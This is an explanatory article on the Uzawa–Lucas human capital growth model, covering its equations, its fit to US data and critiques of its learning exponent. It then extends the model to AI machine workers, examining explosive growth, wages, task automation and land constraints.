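# The Uzawa–Lucas Human Capital Growth Model and AI as Reproducible Skill

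## How Uzawa and Lucas made skill the source of growth, 1965 to 1988

The Uzawa–Lucas model is a mathematical model of long-run economic growth. In it, income per person keeps rising because people spend part of their time raising their skill and the rest producing goods. The Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa built the first version in 1965. Robert Lucas, of the University of Chicago, reworked it for lectures he gave at Cambridge in 1985. Most economists know the model from the printed lectures, *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988).

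Economists call the productive skill of workers human capital. The Uzawa–Lucas model defines it so that one worker with skill 2 produces as much as two workers with skill 1. People acquire skill much as firms acquire machines, by giving up income today to earn more later. The model therefore has a goods sector, which makes output, and a learning sector, in which people raise their skill. The economy's growth rate depends on how people divide their time between the two.

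### Solow's model and the growth it leaves unexplained

Uzawa and Lucas were both amending an older model, which Robert Solow published in 1956. Its core is a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from the quantities of its inputs:

Y = A K^α N^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K the stock of capital (machines and buildings), N the number of workers and A the level of technology. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is capital's share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Lucas takes it to be about 0.25 for the United States between 1909 and 1957.

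Capital in this formula has diminishing returns. With α at 0.25, doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by only 19%, but it doubles the investment needed to equip each year's new workers to the same standard. If people save a constant fraction of output, their investment is eventually just enough to equip the new workers. Capital and output per worker then stop rising.

So income per person can grow forever only if A does. If A grows at a rate μ, output per worker rises by μ directly. Some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which adds a fraction α of the first gain, and further rounds bring total growth to μ/(1−α). US income per person grew at about 1.4% a year over the period, which requires a μ of about 1.05%. Solow's model assumes this rate without explaining where it comes from.

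The model also implies that a country that saves more becomes richer but grows no faster in the long run, which many people still find surprising. Lucas calls this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, and thinks most proposals for raising growth would produce only level effects. If a reform removes an enormous inefficiency, one that was reducing output by 5%, and the gain arrives over ten years, growth is half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its earlier rate. Edward Denison, whose 1961 study supplies most of the US figures in this section, estimated that eliminating all crime and rehabilitating every criminal would add at most 0.03 of a percentage point to growth.

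An unexplained μ was tolerable when studying a single country with steady growth, but Lucas wanted to explain why growth rates differed between countries. Between 1960 and 1980, income per person grew at 7.0% a year in South Korea and 1.4% in India. Differences in saving could not account for such a gap, which left technology as the remaining explanation. But Lucas argued that useful knowledge is open to every country, so when people call Japan more advanced than China, they must mean something about what particular people know. He wanted a theory of how individuals decide to acquire knowledge, and he found most of what he needed in Uzawa's paper.

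### Uzawa's education sector

Uzawa trained as a mathematician in Tokyo and moved from Stanford to Chicago in 1964, according to *Hirofumi Uzawa, 1928-2014*, a profile on the HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought. In 1965 he published "Optimum Technical Change in an Aggregative Model of Economic Growth". He called the model "a mere extension of Solow's aggregate model" in a conversation recorded in 1998 and published as *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell, 2008). His interviewers credit him with a first step toward what economists later called the new growth theory.

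Uzawa's extension of Solow's model replaces unexplained technical progress with an education sector. Some of the labour force makes goods and the rest works in education. The larger the share in education, the faster the efficiency of all labour grows, though each addition to that share brings a smaller gain. This growth does not slow as the level of efficiency rises, so an economy that keeps a constant share of its labour force in education keeps growing at a constant rate. The model attracted Lucas because it produces this sustained growth without assuming a rate of technical progress, μ.

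Lucas changed four things in Uzawa's model. First, the people outside the goods sector are students rather than teachers, as Sasakura (2022) points out in *How Uzawa differs from Lucas*. Second, Lucas made the growth of skill proportional to the time people spend learning, so that time has no diminishing returns. Third, he added an external effect of skill. Fourth, he replaced Uzawa's linear utility, in which people care only about their total consumption after discounting the future at a rate ρ. Lucas's people also dislike uneven consumption over time, and the risk aversion parameter σ measures how strongly.

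### Two equations and one choice

Lucas's goods sector follows the production function

Y = A K^α (u h N)^(1−α) h^γ

where h is the skill of each worker and u the share of working time that people spend producing. The product u h N is the effective workforce: ten people of skill 2 who spend half their time producing count as ten units. A is now constant, so nothing improves from outside.

The last factor, h^γ, is the external effect. Its h is the average skill of the population, which equals each worker's own skill because Lucas assumes that all workers are alike. Everyone produces more when the average person is more skilled. If γ is 0.4, a 10% rise in average skill raises output by about 4%, on top of the gain from each worker's own improvement. No single person can noticeably change the average, so nobody considers this gain when deciding how long to study.

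The learning sector follows a simpler rule:

growth rate of h = B(1−u)

B is the productivity of learning. Skill grows at the rate B if people spend all their time learning, and does not grow if they spend all of it producing. The whole result depends on the assumption that the same study time raises skill by the same percentage, however skilled people already are.

From these two equations Lucas derives a balanced growth path, a path on which output, capital and skill each grow at a constant percentage rate. Call the growth rate of skill ν, so that ν = B(1−u), and let the population grow at n. Output and capital must grow at a common rate on such a path. That rate equals α times itself, from capital, plus (1−α)(ν + n) from the effective workforce, plus γν from the external effect. Solving for it and subtracting n gives the growth rate of income per person:

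g = ν(1−α+γ)/(1−α)

Income per person grows at the same rate as skill if there is no external effect, and faster than skill if there is one. In both cases, growth in skill drives growth in income per person, as μ did in Solow's model.

The remaining step is to find u, the fraction of their time that people spend producing. A household on its best plan must value the last hour equally in production and in study. Lucas expresses this by putting a price on capital and a price on skill and equating the value of what the hour would add to each. Comparing rates of return gives the same formulas more quickly. If a household moves one hour of study from next year to this year, it gives up an hour's pay now and gets an hour's pay back next year, when its pay has grown by g + n because each member earns more and the household has more members. Its members are also more skilled in the meantime, which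 is worth uB because study adds skill at the rate B and the added skill earns money only in the fraction u of their time. The return on studying earlier is therefore g + n + uB.

Against this stands the return people require before they will put off consumption, ρ + σg. They want compensation for impatience, and more of it the faster their consumption is already rising. Setting the two equal gives the growth rate of skill in a market economy:

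ν = (1−α)(B − (ρ−n)) / (σ(1−α+γ) − γ)

A planner who counted everyone's gains would do the sum differently. The extra skill in the year between also raises the output of other people, so its value is not uB but uB multiplied by (1−α+γ)/(1−α). The efficient growth rate of skill follows:

ν* = (1/σ) × (B − (ρ−n)(1−α)/(1−α+γ))

When γ is zero, the two formulas are the same and the market growth rate is optimal. When γ is positive, people in a market economy study too little because part of the return on their study goes to others. For σ = 1, skill growth falls short of the optimal rate by (ρ−n)γ/(1−α+γ), which is small if the external effect is weak or people are patient.

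In both formulas, unlike in Solow's model, a lower ρ, meaning more patient people, permanently raises the growth rate. Sasakura (2023), in *Optimal Schooling for Economic Growth*, proves the same for a more general version without the external effect, in which skill wears out and study time can have diminishing returns. Growth in that version is also higher when the population grows faster, skill decays more slowly or learning is more productive.

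The market formula yields positive growth only if B exceeds ρ−n. Uzawa's model requires the opposite, that the fastest possible growth of skill be less than ρ−n, so Sasakura concludes that the two models cannot describe the same economy. Uzawa's model has this requirement because its utility is linear. People who care only about a discounted total would postpone consumption for ever if income could grow faster than they discount it. Even with skill growth below this limit, some of Uzawa's labour force stays in education because the return on the first few teachers is high. The joint name thus covers two models with different requirements, and since 1988 economists have in practice worked with Lucas's.

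### The fit to US data, 1909 to 1957

Lucas fitted the market version of his model to Denison's figures. US output grew at 2.9% a year and the capital stock at 2.4%. The model implies the two rates are equal, so he averaged them to 2.7%. Hours worked grew at 1.3%, which leaves 1.4% for income per person. Denison also estimated that skill grew at 0.9% a year, based mainly on the workforce's rising schooling and on how much more the better schooled earned.

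Income grew 1.56 times as fast as skill, so with α at 0.25 the formula for g gives an external effect, γ, of 0.417. Calculating B requires the return on capital. Americans saved about 10% of output while capital grew at 2.7% a year, so the capital stock was worth about 3.7 years' output. Its owners received a quarter of output, a return of 6.75%. Study has to earn the same. Subtracting the growth rates of 1.4% and 1.3% from that return leaves 4.05% for uB, and adding the 0.9% growth of skill gives B, just under 5%. The share of time spent producing, u, is therefore 0.82.

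With γ that large, people in a market economy study much less than is efficient. On these estimates, an earlier hour of study returned about 9% to society and 6.75% to the person who studied. How much more people should have studied depends on σ, which the data do not determine, so Lucas calculated the efficient path for three values of σ.

| Path | Growth of skill per year | Share of time producing (u) | Growth of income per person per year |
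|---|---|---|---|
| Market, fitted to US data | 0.9% | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| Efficient, σ = 1 | 2.4% | 0.52 | 3.7% |
| Efficient, σ = 2 | 1.6% | 0.68 | 2.5% |
| Efficient, σ = 3 | 1.4% | 0.72 | 2.2% |

If σ is 1, Americans should have spent nearly half their working time learning, almost three times what they did, and their incomes would have grown more than two percentage points faster each year. Over the 48 years of Denison's data, this would have made them about three times as rich by 1957 as growth of 1.4% a year did, ignoring the output they would have given up at the start to study.

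Lucas immediately warned readers against this conclusion, saying that "very little" followed for policy. Solow's model fits the same US data exactly as well, and in it the market growth rate is already efficient. Adding some outside technical progress back into Lucas's production function also produces a family of models between the two, all of which fit the data.

The estimate of 0.417 for γ is weak because it uses no evidence about spillovers between people. It is a residual, chosen to reconcile 1.4% growth in income with 0.9% growth in skill, so it includes anything else that raised incomes, such as what Solow would have called technology. It also assumes that Denison measured all the skill people gained. Lucas considers the alternative that γ is zero. Skill must then have grown at 1.4%, people must have spent about 28% of their time acquiring it, and the missing 0.5% would be learning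 outside school, such as training on the job. This is also reasonable, and it would mean that Americans studied the right amount. The data cannot distinguish between the two cases, and the argument that people study too little depends on which is right.

Lucas also assumes that people study up to the point where the private return matches the cost, although the US government subsidised schooling heavily. He defends this by arguing that most of the subsidy went to early schooling that nearly everyone would have had anyway. This may well hold for primary school, but it is harder to accept for state universities.

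### What the external effect was for

The US exercise was secondary to Lucas's search for a model in which poor countries could stay poor, since Solow's model implies that countries with the same tastes and technology converge to the same income. In Lucas's model, an economy that starts with little capital and little skill grows at the same rate as a rich one with the same parameters and never catches up. The model is therefore consistent with income gaps of any size, but not with the differences in growth rates between South Korea and India that had prompted the work.

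Part of this was conjecture, as Lucas admitted, because he had solved only for balanced paths. Later authors worked out the rest, and Sasakura lists their results. Caballé and Santos showed in 1993 that without an external effect, every starting point leads to some balanced path. Xie found in 1994 that when the external effect is strong enough, many market paths lead from the same starting point, contrary to Lucas's guess.

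The external effect matters more for wages. A worker of given skill earns the same in rich and poor countries if γ is zero, but more in a rich country if γ is positive, because the people around the worker are more skilled. Pay for a fixed level of skill then rises on a balanced path at γν/(1−α) a year, or 0.5% on the US estimates.

Economists now stress this side of the work. Stokey (2025), in *Lucas on Economic Development*, a survey of everything Lucas wrote on the subject, identifies spillovers of knowledge between people as a key mechanism, calls external effects "crucial" and notes that he gave physical capital a distinctly secondary place. That is a fair reading of his aims, but the external effect has a narrower role in the 1988 equations. It makes income grow faster than skill, makes the market path differ from the efficient one, and makes wages for the same skill differ between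 countries. If γ is set to zero, which removes the effect, income per person still rises forever, at the rate at which people add to their skill.

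## Why the model needs skill to breed skill at a constant rate

Income per person in Lucas's model rises at a steady rate because the same study time always adds the same percentage to people's skill. To see how much depends on this, put an exponent, φ, on existing skill in the learning rule:

dh/dt = B(1−u) h^φ

The left side is the amount of skill a person gains per year. The learning exponent φ measures how strongly existing skill speeds further gains. At φ = 0, existing skill makes no difference, so people add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the skill they already have. Lucas assumes that φ is exactly 1, which means that people with twice the skill gain twice as much from a year's study, and skill grows by the same percentage every year.

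Dividing by h gives the growth rate of skill, B(1−u)h^(φ−1). Without the external effect, income per person grows at this rate too, so call both g. Each 1% rise in skill changes g by about (φ−1)%, and skill is rising at the rate g, so g itself changes at the rate (φ−1)g. If people keep dividing their time as before, growth after t years is

g(t) = g0 / (1 − (φ−1) g0 t)

where g0 is growth at the start. The table applies this formula to the 0.9% a year at which skill grows in Lucas's US figures. The results are an illustration and do not come from Lucas.

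| Learning exponent (φ) | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 500 years | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62% | 0.28% | Fades; half the starting rate after 222 years |
| 0.9 | 0.83% | 0.62% | Fades; half the starting rate after 1,111 years |
| 1 | 0.90% | 0.90% | Constant |
| 1.1 | 0.99% | 1.64% | Infinite after 1,111 years |
| 1.5 | 1.64% | – | Infinite after 222 years |

When φ is above 1, skill becomes infinite in finite time because it doubles faster and faster. At φ = 1.1, the first doubling takes 74 years and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1,111 years. When φ is below 1, growth slows, but the effect is less extreme. At φ = 0.9, people after 1,111 years are about 1,000 times as skilled as at the start, compared with 22,000 times at a constant growth rate.

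Historical data can hardly distinguish an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1. Over a century, skill multiplies by 2.4 with the first and 2.6 with the second, and estimates of skill based on schooling and wages are unlikely to be that accurate. An exponent of 0.5 or 1.5 would be easier to detect.

Lucas discussed only exponents below 1. Growth then tends to zero however much time people spend learning, so skill would complicate Solow's model without replacing its unexplained technical progress. Solow (1994) pointed out in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* that an exponent slightly above 1 is just as destructive, and said he had not seen anyone acknowledge this. His example is an economy whose output is its capital to the power 1.05. A 20% rise in capital then raises output by a little over 21%, which he thought might be impossible to tell from 20% in real data. Yet a country like France or Germany,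 investing a tenth of its output, would reach infinite output in about 200 years. Solow considered it wildly implausible that the exponent would be exactly 1.

The 200-year figure assumes, as Solow did, that capital is worth one year's output and so grows at 10% a year from the start. If capital is worth 3.7 years' output, as in Lucas's US figures, the explosion comes after about 740 years. Solow did not mean the date literally, and his point holds either way. For the explosion in the skill example to be at least a million years away, φ could be no higher than about 1.0001.

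Whether the exponent is exactly 1 matters little for describing the twentieth century, since any exponent near 1 gives nearly the same path. But Lucas wanted the model to explain why growth can continue indefinitely, and for that purpose the difference matters.

### Learning slows with age and ends with death

People gain skill quickly when young, then more slowly, then not at all, which suggests that each further percentage point is harder to get and φ is below 1. Lucas raised this objection and answered it by citing Rosen's *A Theory of Life Earnings* (1976). An older worker has fewer years left to use a new skill, so learning pays less even if it is no harder. Without discounting, a 1% gain in skill is worth 40% of a year's pay to someone with forty years of work ahead, and 5% to someone with five. If φ is 1, the study time needed for that gain costs both workers the same share of a year's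 pay, so the younger one may well study when the older one does not.

According to Lucas, Rosen showed that a learning rule with an exponent of 1 is consistent with the evidence on individual earnings. This answers the objection but only weakly supports the exponent, because slightly harder learning combined with shorter horizons would produce much the same careers.

Death is a bigger problem, because Lucas's equation describes a household that lives for ever, while real people's skill is lost when they die. Lucas noted that if nobody passed skill on, a family's total skill would stay constant however hard each member studied. He therefore had to assume that new members of a family start with skill proportional to what their elders have reached. The proportion can be well below one. If a generation lasts 30 years and people multiply their starting skill by five over a lifetime, growth of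 0.9% a year requires each generation to start with about 26% of its elders' final skill.

The proportion of their parents' skill at which children start must, however, stay the same as skill rises. This is a second assumption, as exact as φ = 1. If doubling the parents' skill less than doubles their children's starting level, growth dies out, even if every individual learns just as Lucas's rule describes. Lucas concluded that acquiring skill is a "social activity", with no counterpart in the accumulation of machines. He gave no evidence that children's starting skill is proportional to their parents' skill.

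Bils and Klenow, in *Does Schooling Cause Growth?*, built a model around this ability to build on the skill of one's elders. Countries with more schooling tend to grow faster. Using estimates of how much each year of school adds to wages, Bils and Klenow found that the effect of schooling on growth explains less than a third of this pattern. Inherited skill therefore contributes less to growth than the raw correlation suggests, though this result doesn't test the exponent.

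### Skill and knowledge

Even with generous inheritance, people can study for only so many years. In *The Growth of Nations* (1995), the economist Gregory Mankiw distinguished knowledge from human capital, which Lucas's h combines. Knowledge is what society understands about how the world works, and human capital is the resources it has spent teaching people that understanding. In his crude version, knowledge is the quality of the textbooks, and human capital is the time people have spent reading them. Mankiw thought that reading time probably has diminishing returns even if knowledge does not. *The Lucas Growth Model*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, credits him with the stronger argument that finite lives limit how much human capital anyone can have. If so, more schooling can prolong a period of growth, but only knowledge could sustain it forever.

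Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) had already made a similar case. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, and the skill disappears when its owner dies. A design for a disk drive remains after its inventor dies, and any number of factories can use it at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Romer objected that models like Lucas's combine skill with knowledge that can outlive the people who have it. His own model gives each a separate variable and makes designs the source of growth.

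A defender of Lucas could reply that h measures people's productivity, not their years of study, and so has no obvious ceiling. An engineer today may have studied for as long as one in 1900 and still be far more productive because the courses are better. But the courses improved because people discovered new things to teach, so this reply preserves the equation by making growth in skill depend on new knowledge. Mankiw presents a version of the Uzawa–Lucas model in which the second sector is universities and their product is knowledge.

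Relabelling h as knowledge does not quite work either. People in Lucas's model choose how long to study by weighing their own future pay, but the Johns Hopkins notes point out that no individual contributes more than a trivial part of humanity's knowledge. The notes conclude that the model is more useful for working out what people should do than for describing what they do.

Growth accounting also suggests that skill is not the main source of growth. Economists measure the growth of capital, hours and schooling, estimate how much these should have raised output, and credit the rest to productivity. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites 2014 estimates by John Fernald and Charles Jones that attribute 20% of US growth since 1950 to better education and 58% to the rising share of people doing research.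 The research figure depends on Jones's own theory of growth, but the small share for education is a problem for Lucas's model even if that theory is wrong.

Lucas answered that people learn much of what they know outside school. *Human Capital and Growth* (Lucas 2015) describes a model in which people learn more when they deal with more productive people, and in which skill can account for all observed growth. Lucas showed that the model is consistent with census data on earnings. As with Rosen, this means the theory fits the data, but a theory based on research might fit equally well.

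Estimates of how much skill contributes to income also depend on how economists interpret wages. Benjamin Jones found in 2014 that differences in human capital could explain the entire income gap between countries, once he allowed for skilled and unskilled workers being imperfect substitutes. Caselli and Ciccone (2019), in *The Human Capital Stock*, traced this result to his assumption that, for a given supply of skilled workers, their higher pay reflects only their own qualities. If technology and institutions also raise that pay, Jones credited skill with some of their effect. The dispute is about income levels rather than growth, but anyone who measures the growth of skill from wages also has to decide how much of the pay to attribute to skill.

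### Davidson's objection to an exponent of exactly 1

While investigating whether AI could raise the growth of world output above 30% a year, Davidson checked which of the main growth models give a good reason to expect steady growth. He thinks Lucas's model does not, on either reading of h.

Suppose first that h is one person's skill. With φ at 1, someone who knows twice as much learns exactly twice as fast. Davidson asks why they should not learn 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast, which would put φ at about 0.93 or 1.07. In the skill example, the lower value would halve the growth rate in about 1,500 years, and the higher one would make it infinite in about 1,600. People also learn by copying one another's discoveries, and he sees no reason why this effect and the direct benefit of one's own skill should add up to exactly 1. He also makes the familiar point that minds and lifespans are finite.

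If h is instead all of humanity's scientific and technical knowledge, then 1−u is the share of people who are scientists. Existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, but the easiest discoveries may already be gone. Again, nothing ensures that these two effects make φ exactly 1. This reading also has a problem that Davidson considers severe. In Lucas's equation, the rate of discovery depends on the fraction of people who are scientists, not their number, so a world of eight billion people would learn no faster than a village with the same share of scientists. If the number mattered and φ stayed at 1, doubling the population would double the growth rate of knowledge, and steady population growth would make that rate rise exponentially.

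Lucas's model is not unusual in needing an exact condition. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that steady growth requires one in a very wide class of models. Davidson does not think every such condition is a fault. Output plausibly doubles when a country doubles its factories, equipment and workers, because it can run two copies of everything, which is a reason to expect an exponent of exactly 1. There is no equivalent argument for learning. Davidson admits that judging which exact conditions are acceptable is "more of an art than a science", but Lucas's condition seems hard to defend as more than a convenient approximation.

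The criticism also applies to Romer's model, which has an exponent of exactly 1 on the existing stock of designs. Moving from skill to knowledge deals with finite lives but doesn't solve Solow's problem.

### Jones's way out

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of research that works without the exact exponent. In outline, with A now standing for the stock of ideas and R for the number of researchers:

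growth rate of A = c R^λ A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ measures the return to adding researchers and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as people discover more of them. It equals 1−φ, so Romer's assumption is β = 0, while Jones assumes β is positive.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth would fade. With a growing number it settles down. If A grows too quickly, ideas become harder faster than researchers multiply, and growth slows; if A grows too slowly, the opposite happens. The growth rate stops changing when the two forces balance, and since researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever, this gives

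long-run growth of A = λn/β

where n is population growth. Income per person grows in proportion to this rate. A small error in β now does little damage. Suppose that λ is 1 and the population grows at 2% a year. Growth of A is 1% a year if β is 2, and 0.95% if β is 2.1. A change of 0.1 in Lucas's exponent made the difference between steady growth and infinity.

Economists call such a model semi-endogenous, because growth comes from deliberate research but its long-run rate depends on population, which most versions take as given. Spending more time on learning or research doesn't raise the long-run growth rate, as more time spent learning does in Lucas's model. Moving more people into research has only a level effect, like higher saving in Solow's model, because the share of people doing research does not appear in the formula for that rate.

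Jones's model still needs an exact exponent, because steady growth requires a population that grows in proportion to its size, which is Lucas's learning rule applied to people. Davidson reports that Jones defends this on the biological ground that twice as many people have twice as many children. Davidson finds this acceptable as an account of the past, because world population grew roughly exponentially over the last century. Population growth slowed during that time while incomes kept rising steadily, but Davidson treats this as only weak evidence against Jones, because the share of people doing research was also rising, and so was their education.

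Neither trend can last. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably by 2100. Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen, based on a model of this type, that income per person will grow by an average of only 0.45% a year to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. Davidson is not certain enough of the theory to rule out steady growth, and gives about a 25% chance that income per person in the leading economies will keep growing at around 2% a year until 2100. If the number of researchers stopped growing, Jones's equation would reduce to the learning rule with φ below 1, and growth would fade as it does in the first two rows of the table.

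## When the workers can be copied: AI in the production of goods

Households in Lucas's model can turn output into equipment and time into skill, but they cannot turn output into more people. The workforce grows at rate n however rich the economy becomes. AI that could do a person's job would remove this limit, because its owners could spend output on more of it. Labour would become a reproducible input, meaning that people could increase its stock by investing.

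Davidson considers what this would do to growth in the standard models. He starts with William Nordhaus's model, in which capital substitutes easily for labour and machines improve at a steady rate. Growth then rises without limit, although output does not become infinite at any finite date. Davidson adds in passing that Lucas's model gives the same result. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023), does not cite Lucas. The following derivation is a simple illustration, not Davidson's own.

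### Replacing skilled people with skilled machines

A machine worker is a running copy of an AI system together with the hardware it needs, including a robot body if the job is physical. Suppose that a machine worker can do everything that a person of the same skill does. Write M for the number of machine workers, and let h stand for their skill rather than people's. Without the external effect, and once machines greatly outnumber people, Lucas's production function becomes

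Y = A K^α (hM)^(1−α)

The shape is the same as before, but both K and M now come from investment. Let p be the price of a machine worker. Owners get the most output by putting a fraction α of their total capital, V, into ordinary equipment and the rest into machine workers. Output is then

Y = Z (h/p)^(1−α) V

where Z is a constant. Doubling V doubles output, so the diminishing returns that stop growth in Solow's model have gone. If owners invest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, then

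growth rate of V = s Z (h/p)^(1−α)

In Lucas's model, income growth depends on how fast skill is rising, but with machine workers it depends on the level of skill. Constant skill therefore gives constant growth, probably faster than today's. If skill rises at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate rises exponentially, so income grows double-exponentially.

If α is 1/3, each doubling of machine skill multiplies the growth rate of capital by 1.59. If capital starts out growing at 5% a year and skill doubles every year, capital will be growing at 50% a year after five years, and will continue at that rate if skill then stops rising. While skill is rising, output grows faster than capital, because improvements to existing machines alone raise output by 59% a year.

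The pace of double-exponential growth depends entirely on how quickly machines improve. The formula uses skill per unit of cost, h/p. Doubling every year would be absurd for human skill but is less so for software. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. If skill instead grew at 0.9% a year, Lucas's figure for Americans, the growth rate of capital would take about 115 years to double.

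Machine workers also make the learning exponent less critical. If it is below 1, growth still rises as long as skill does, but more slowly. The exact condition now applies to the goods sector instead, where output must double when equipment and machine workers double.

People's wages do not follow output in this economy. An employer will pay a person no more than the cost of getting the same work from a machine, so better machines push down the wage for a given human skill. Trammell and Korinek derive the condition in a similar model: wages rise only if general productivity grows more than α times as fast as the productivity of machine workers per unit of cost. If α is 1/3, machine skill doubles every year and nothing else improves, wages fall by about 21% a year. This result assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, abundant machines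 make human work more valuable, and wages can rise rapidly. In both cases labour's share of income falls towards zero.

### Skill that many machines can share

An AI model's skill lies in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Weights are nonrival, like the designs in Romer's model, whereas a person's skill is available only during that person's working hours. The hardware that runs the model is rival, because a chip busy with one job cannot give the same computing time to another. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out that developers can spread the cost of training over every copy, and can copy the best system instead of hiring from a population of mixed ability.

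Lucas built his model on the choice between producing and studying, which copying largely removes. For a million people to learn something, each of them has to take time away from work. One training run is enough for a million machine workers, and the existing ones can keep working during it. Raising skill by 1% therefore costs about the same for a million machine workers as for a thousand, but is worth a thousand times as much.

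Death also stops being a problem, because a new copy of an AI system starts with all of the original's skill.

More copies still need more hardware. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level AI systems, if the software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months, whereas a human population growing at 1% a year takes 70 years to double. If chip capacity kept growing at that rate, it would match the US workforce of 165 million in a little over three years.

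*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for something that works like labour in production but accumulates like capital. Its production function takes physical capital, human labour and artificial labour as inputs. Artificial labour combines quantity and quality in one number, so it corresponds to the product hM. This is convenient, but it doesn't separate skill, which a developer pays for once, from hardware, which an owner pays for with every copy.

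They also differ in asking when automation can pay for itself, meaning that the savings of those who own capital and artificial labour are enough to finance further automation. In an economy where machines do all the work, it trivially can, because there is no other income. During the transition, however, some of the money comes from workers' savings, and rapid automation could reduce the wages that finance it. Edhan and Hellman find that a larger stock of artificial labour always increases savings from non-labour income, but its effect on wages depends on how easily it substitutes for people. Their results concern whether the economy reaches the all-machine case, which the growth formula above assumes.

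### How cheap a machine worker must be

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what machine workers would have to cost for growth to be explosive, which they, like Davidson, define as growth of world output above 30% a year. Their model is the one above with technology and skill held constant and labour's exponent set at 0.7. Using the size of the US workforce and capital stock, they find that growth passes 30% if

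p ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The exponent is 1/0.7. Growth is proportional to the saving rate and to the price raised to the power −0.7, so a tenfold higher price cuts growth by a factor of five.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the price at about $15,000, based on the cost of computing in 2023 and Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price a saving rate of 20% is just enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. The table applies their formula to other prices. The growth rates and saving rates are calculated from the formula and are not figures they give.

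| Price of a machine worker | Reason for the price | Growth if people save 20% | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Computing becomes ten times cheaper | 151% | 4% |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 30% | 20% |
| $115,000 | The estimate plus a $100,000 robot | 7% | 83% |
| $150,000 | The brain does ten times as much computing | 6% | 100% |

The robot in the third row is priced at the figure Erdil and Besiroglu report for industrial machines such as spot welders. They leave robots out of the main calculation because robot prices may fall as production expands. That may be right, but at this price the result holds only for work that can be done without a physical body.

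The threshold also leaves out depreciation. The price estimate assumes that chips last three years, so owners would have to replace about a third of the machine workforce each year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if capital wears out at 30% a year, people must save 40% of output, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

Falling computing prices work in the other direction. One cited estimate is that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which makes it ten times cheaper in about eight. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that explosive growth would begin as soon as human-level AI existed, but better evidence that it could follow within a decade or two.

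### Tasks that still need people

These results assume that machines can do every job. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead study an economy in which production consists of many equally important tasks. Machines can do a share b of these tasks, and people have to do the rest.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, a shortage in one task holds back the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with people's skill h added to the model, output is

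Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/(hL))

where K is the stock of machines of all kinds and L the number of people. However many machines there are, output cannot exceed hL/(1−b)². If machines can do half the tasks, the limit is four times what people would produce by doing everything themselves. At 90% it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times.

Once the automated share stops rising and machines are plentiful, income per person can grow only as fast as people gain skill. Growth then returns to the rate in Lucas's model, but with income at a much higher level.

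A level effect of this size could still produce explosive growth while it lasted. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same 100-fold example, and a 100-fold rise takes less than 18 years if output grows at more than 30% a year. But in this example, reaching even half the limit takes machines equivalent to 81 times the human workforce.

The limit is also very sensitive to the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. With 90% of tasks automated, an elasticity of 0.45 gives a limit of 66 times the original output, while 0.87 gives about 50 million times, which is no limit in practice. Since these estimates describe capital and labour as a whole, they may be a poor guide to how well one task replaces another.

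The automated share of tasks can also keep rising. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can be steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks annually adds about 2% to growth, because people concentrate on fewer tasks. This raises output just as greater skill would, so anyone looking only at total output could mistake it for the rising skill in Lucas's model.

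Capital's share of income need not rise much as automation spreads. Automated goods become cheap, so people spend a smaller part of their income on them, as they have with food. William Baumol described this pattern, known as cost disease, in 1967. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, capital's share settles at about a third even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%.

Growth could reach 30% through gradual automation alone only if machines took over about an eighth of the remaining tasks every year. Davidson notes that such models assume displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks, which seems unlikely at that pace.

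Employers have also created new tasks as they automated old ones. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks can continue to keep growth in its present form, because people have a finite set of abilities and a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too. b would then equal 1, and people's skill would drop out of the equation. If machines also kept improving, growth would be double-exponential, as in the altered version of Lucas's model.

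### Land and the charge of a knife-edge

Even machines that could do all work would need space, minerals and energy, which investment cannot create. Economists call such inputs fixed factors and usually refer to them as land. Trammell and Korinek put land's share of income at no more than 5% and show that growth then settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating forever.

To apply this to Lucas's model, suppose that equipment receives 35% of income, labour 60% and land 5%, with a constant population and human skill rising at 2% a year:

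Y = K^0.35 (hL)^0.60 T^0.05

where T is the quantity of land. On a balanced growth path, output and capital grow at the same rate g. Before automation, g equals 0.35g plus 0.60 × 2%, which gives 1.8%. After automation, machine workers replace L and their number also grows at g. If their skill rises at the same 2%, g equals 0.95g plus 1.2%, which gives 24%. The table shows how the result changes with land's share, keeping equipment's share at 35%.

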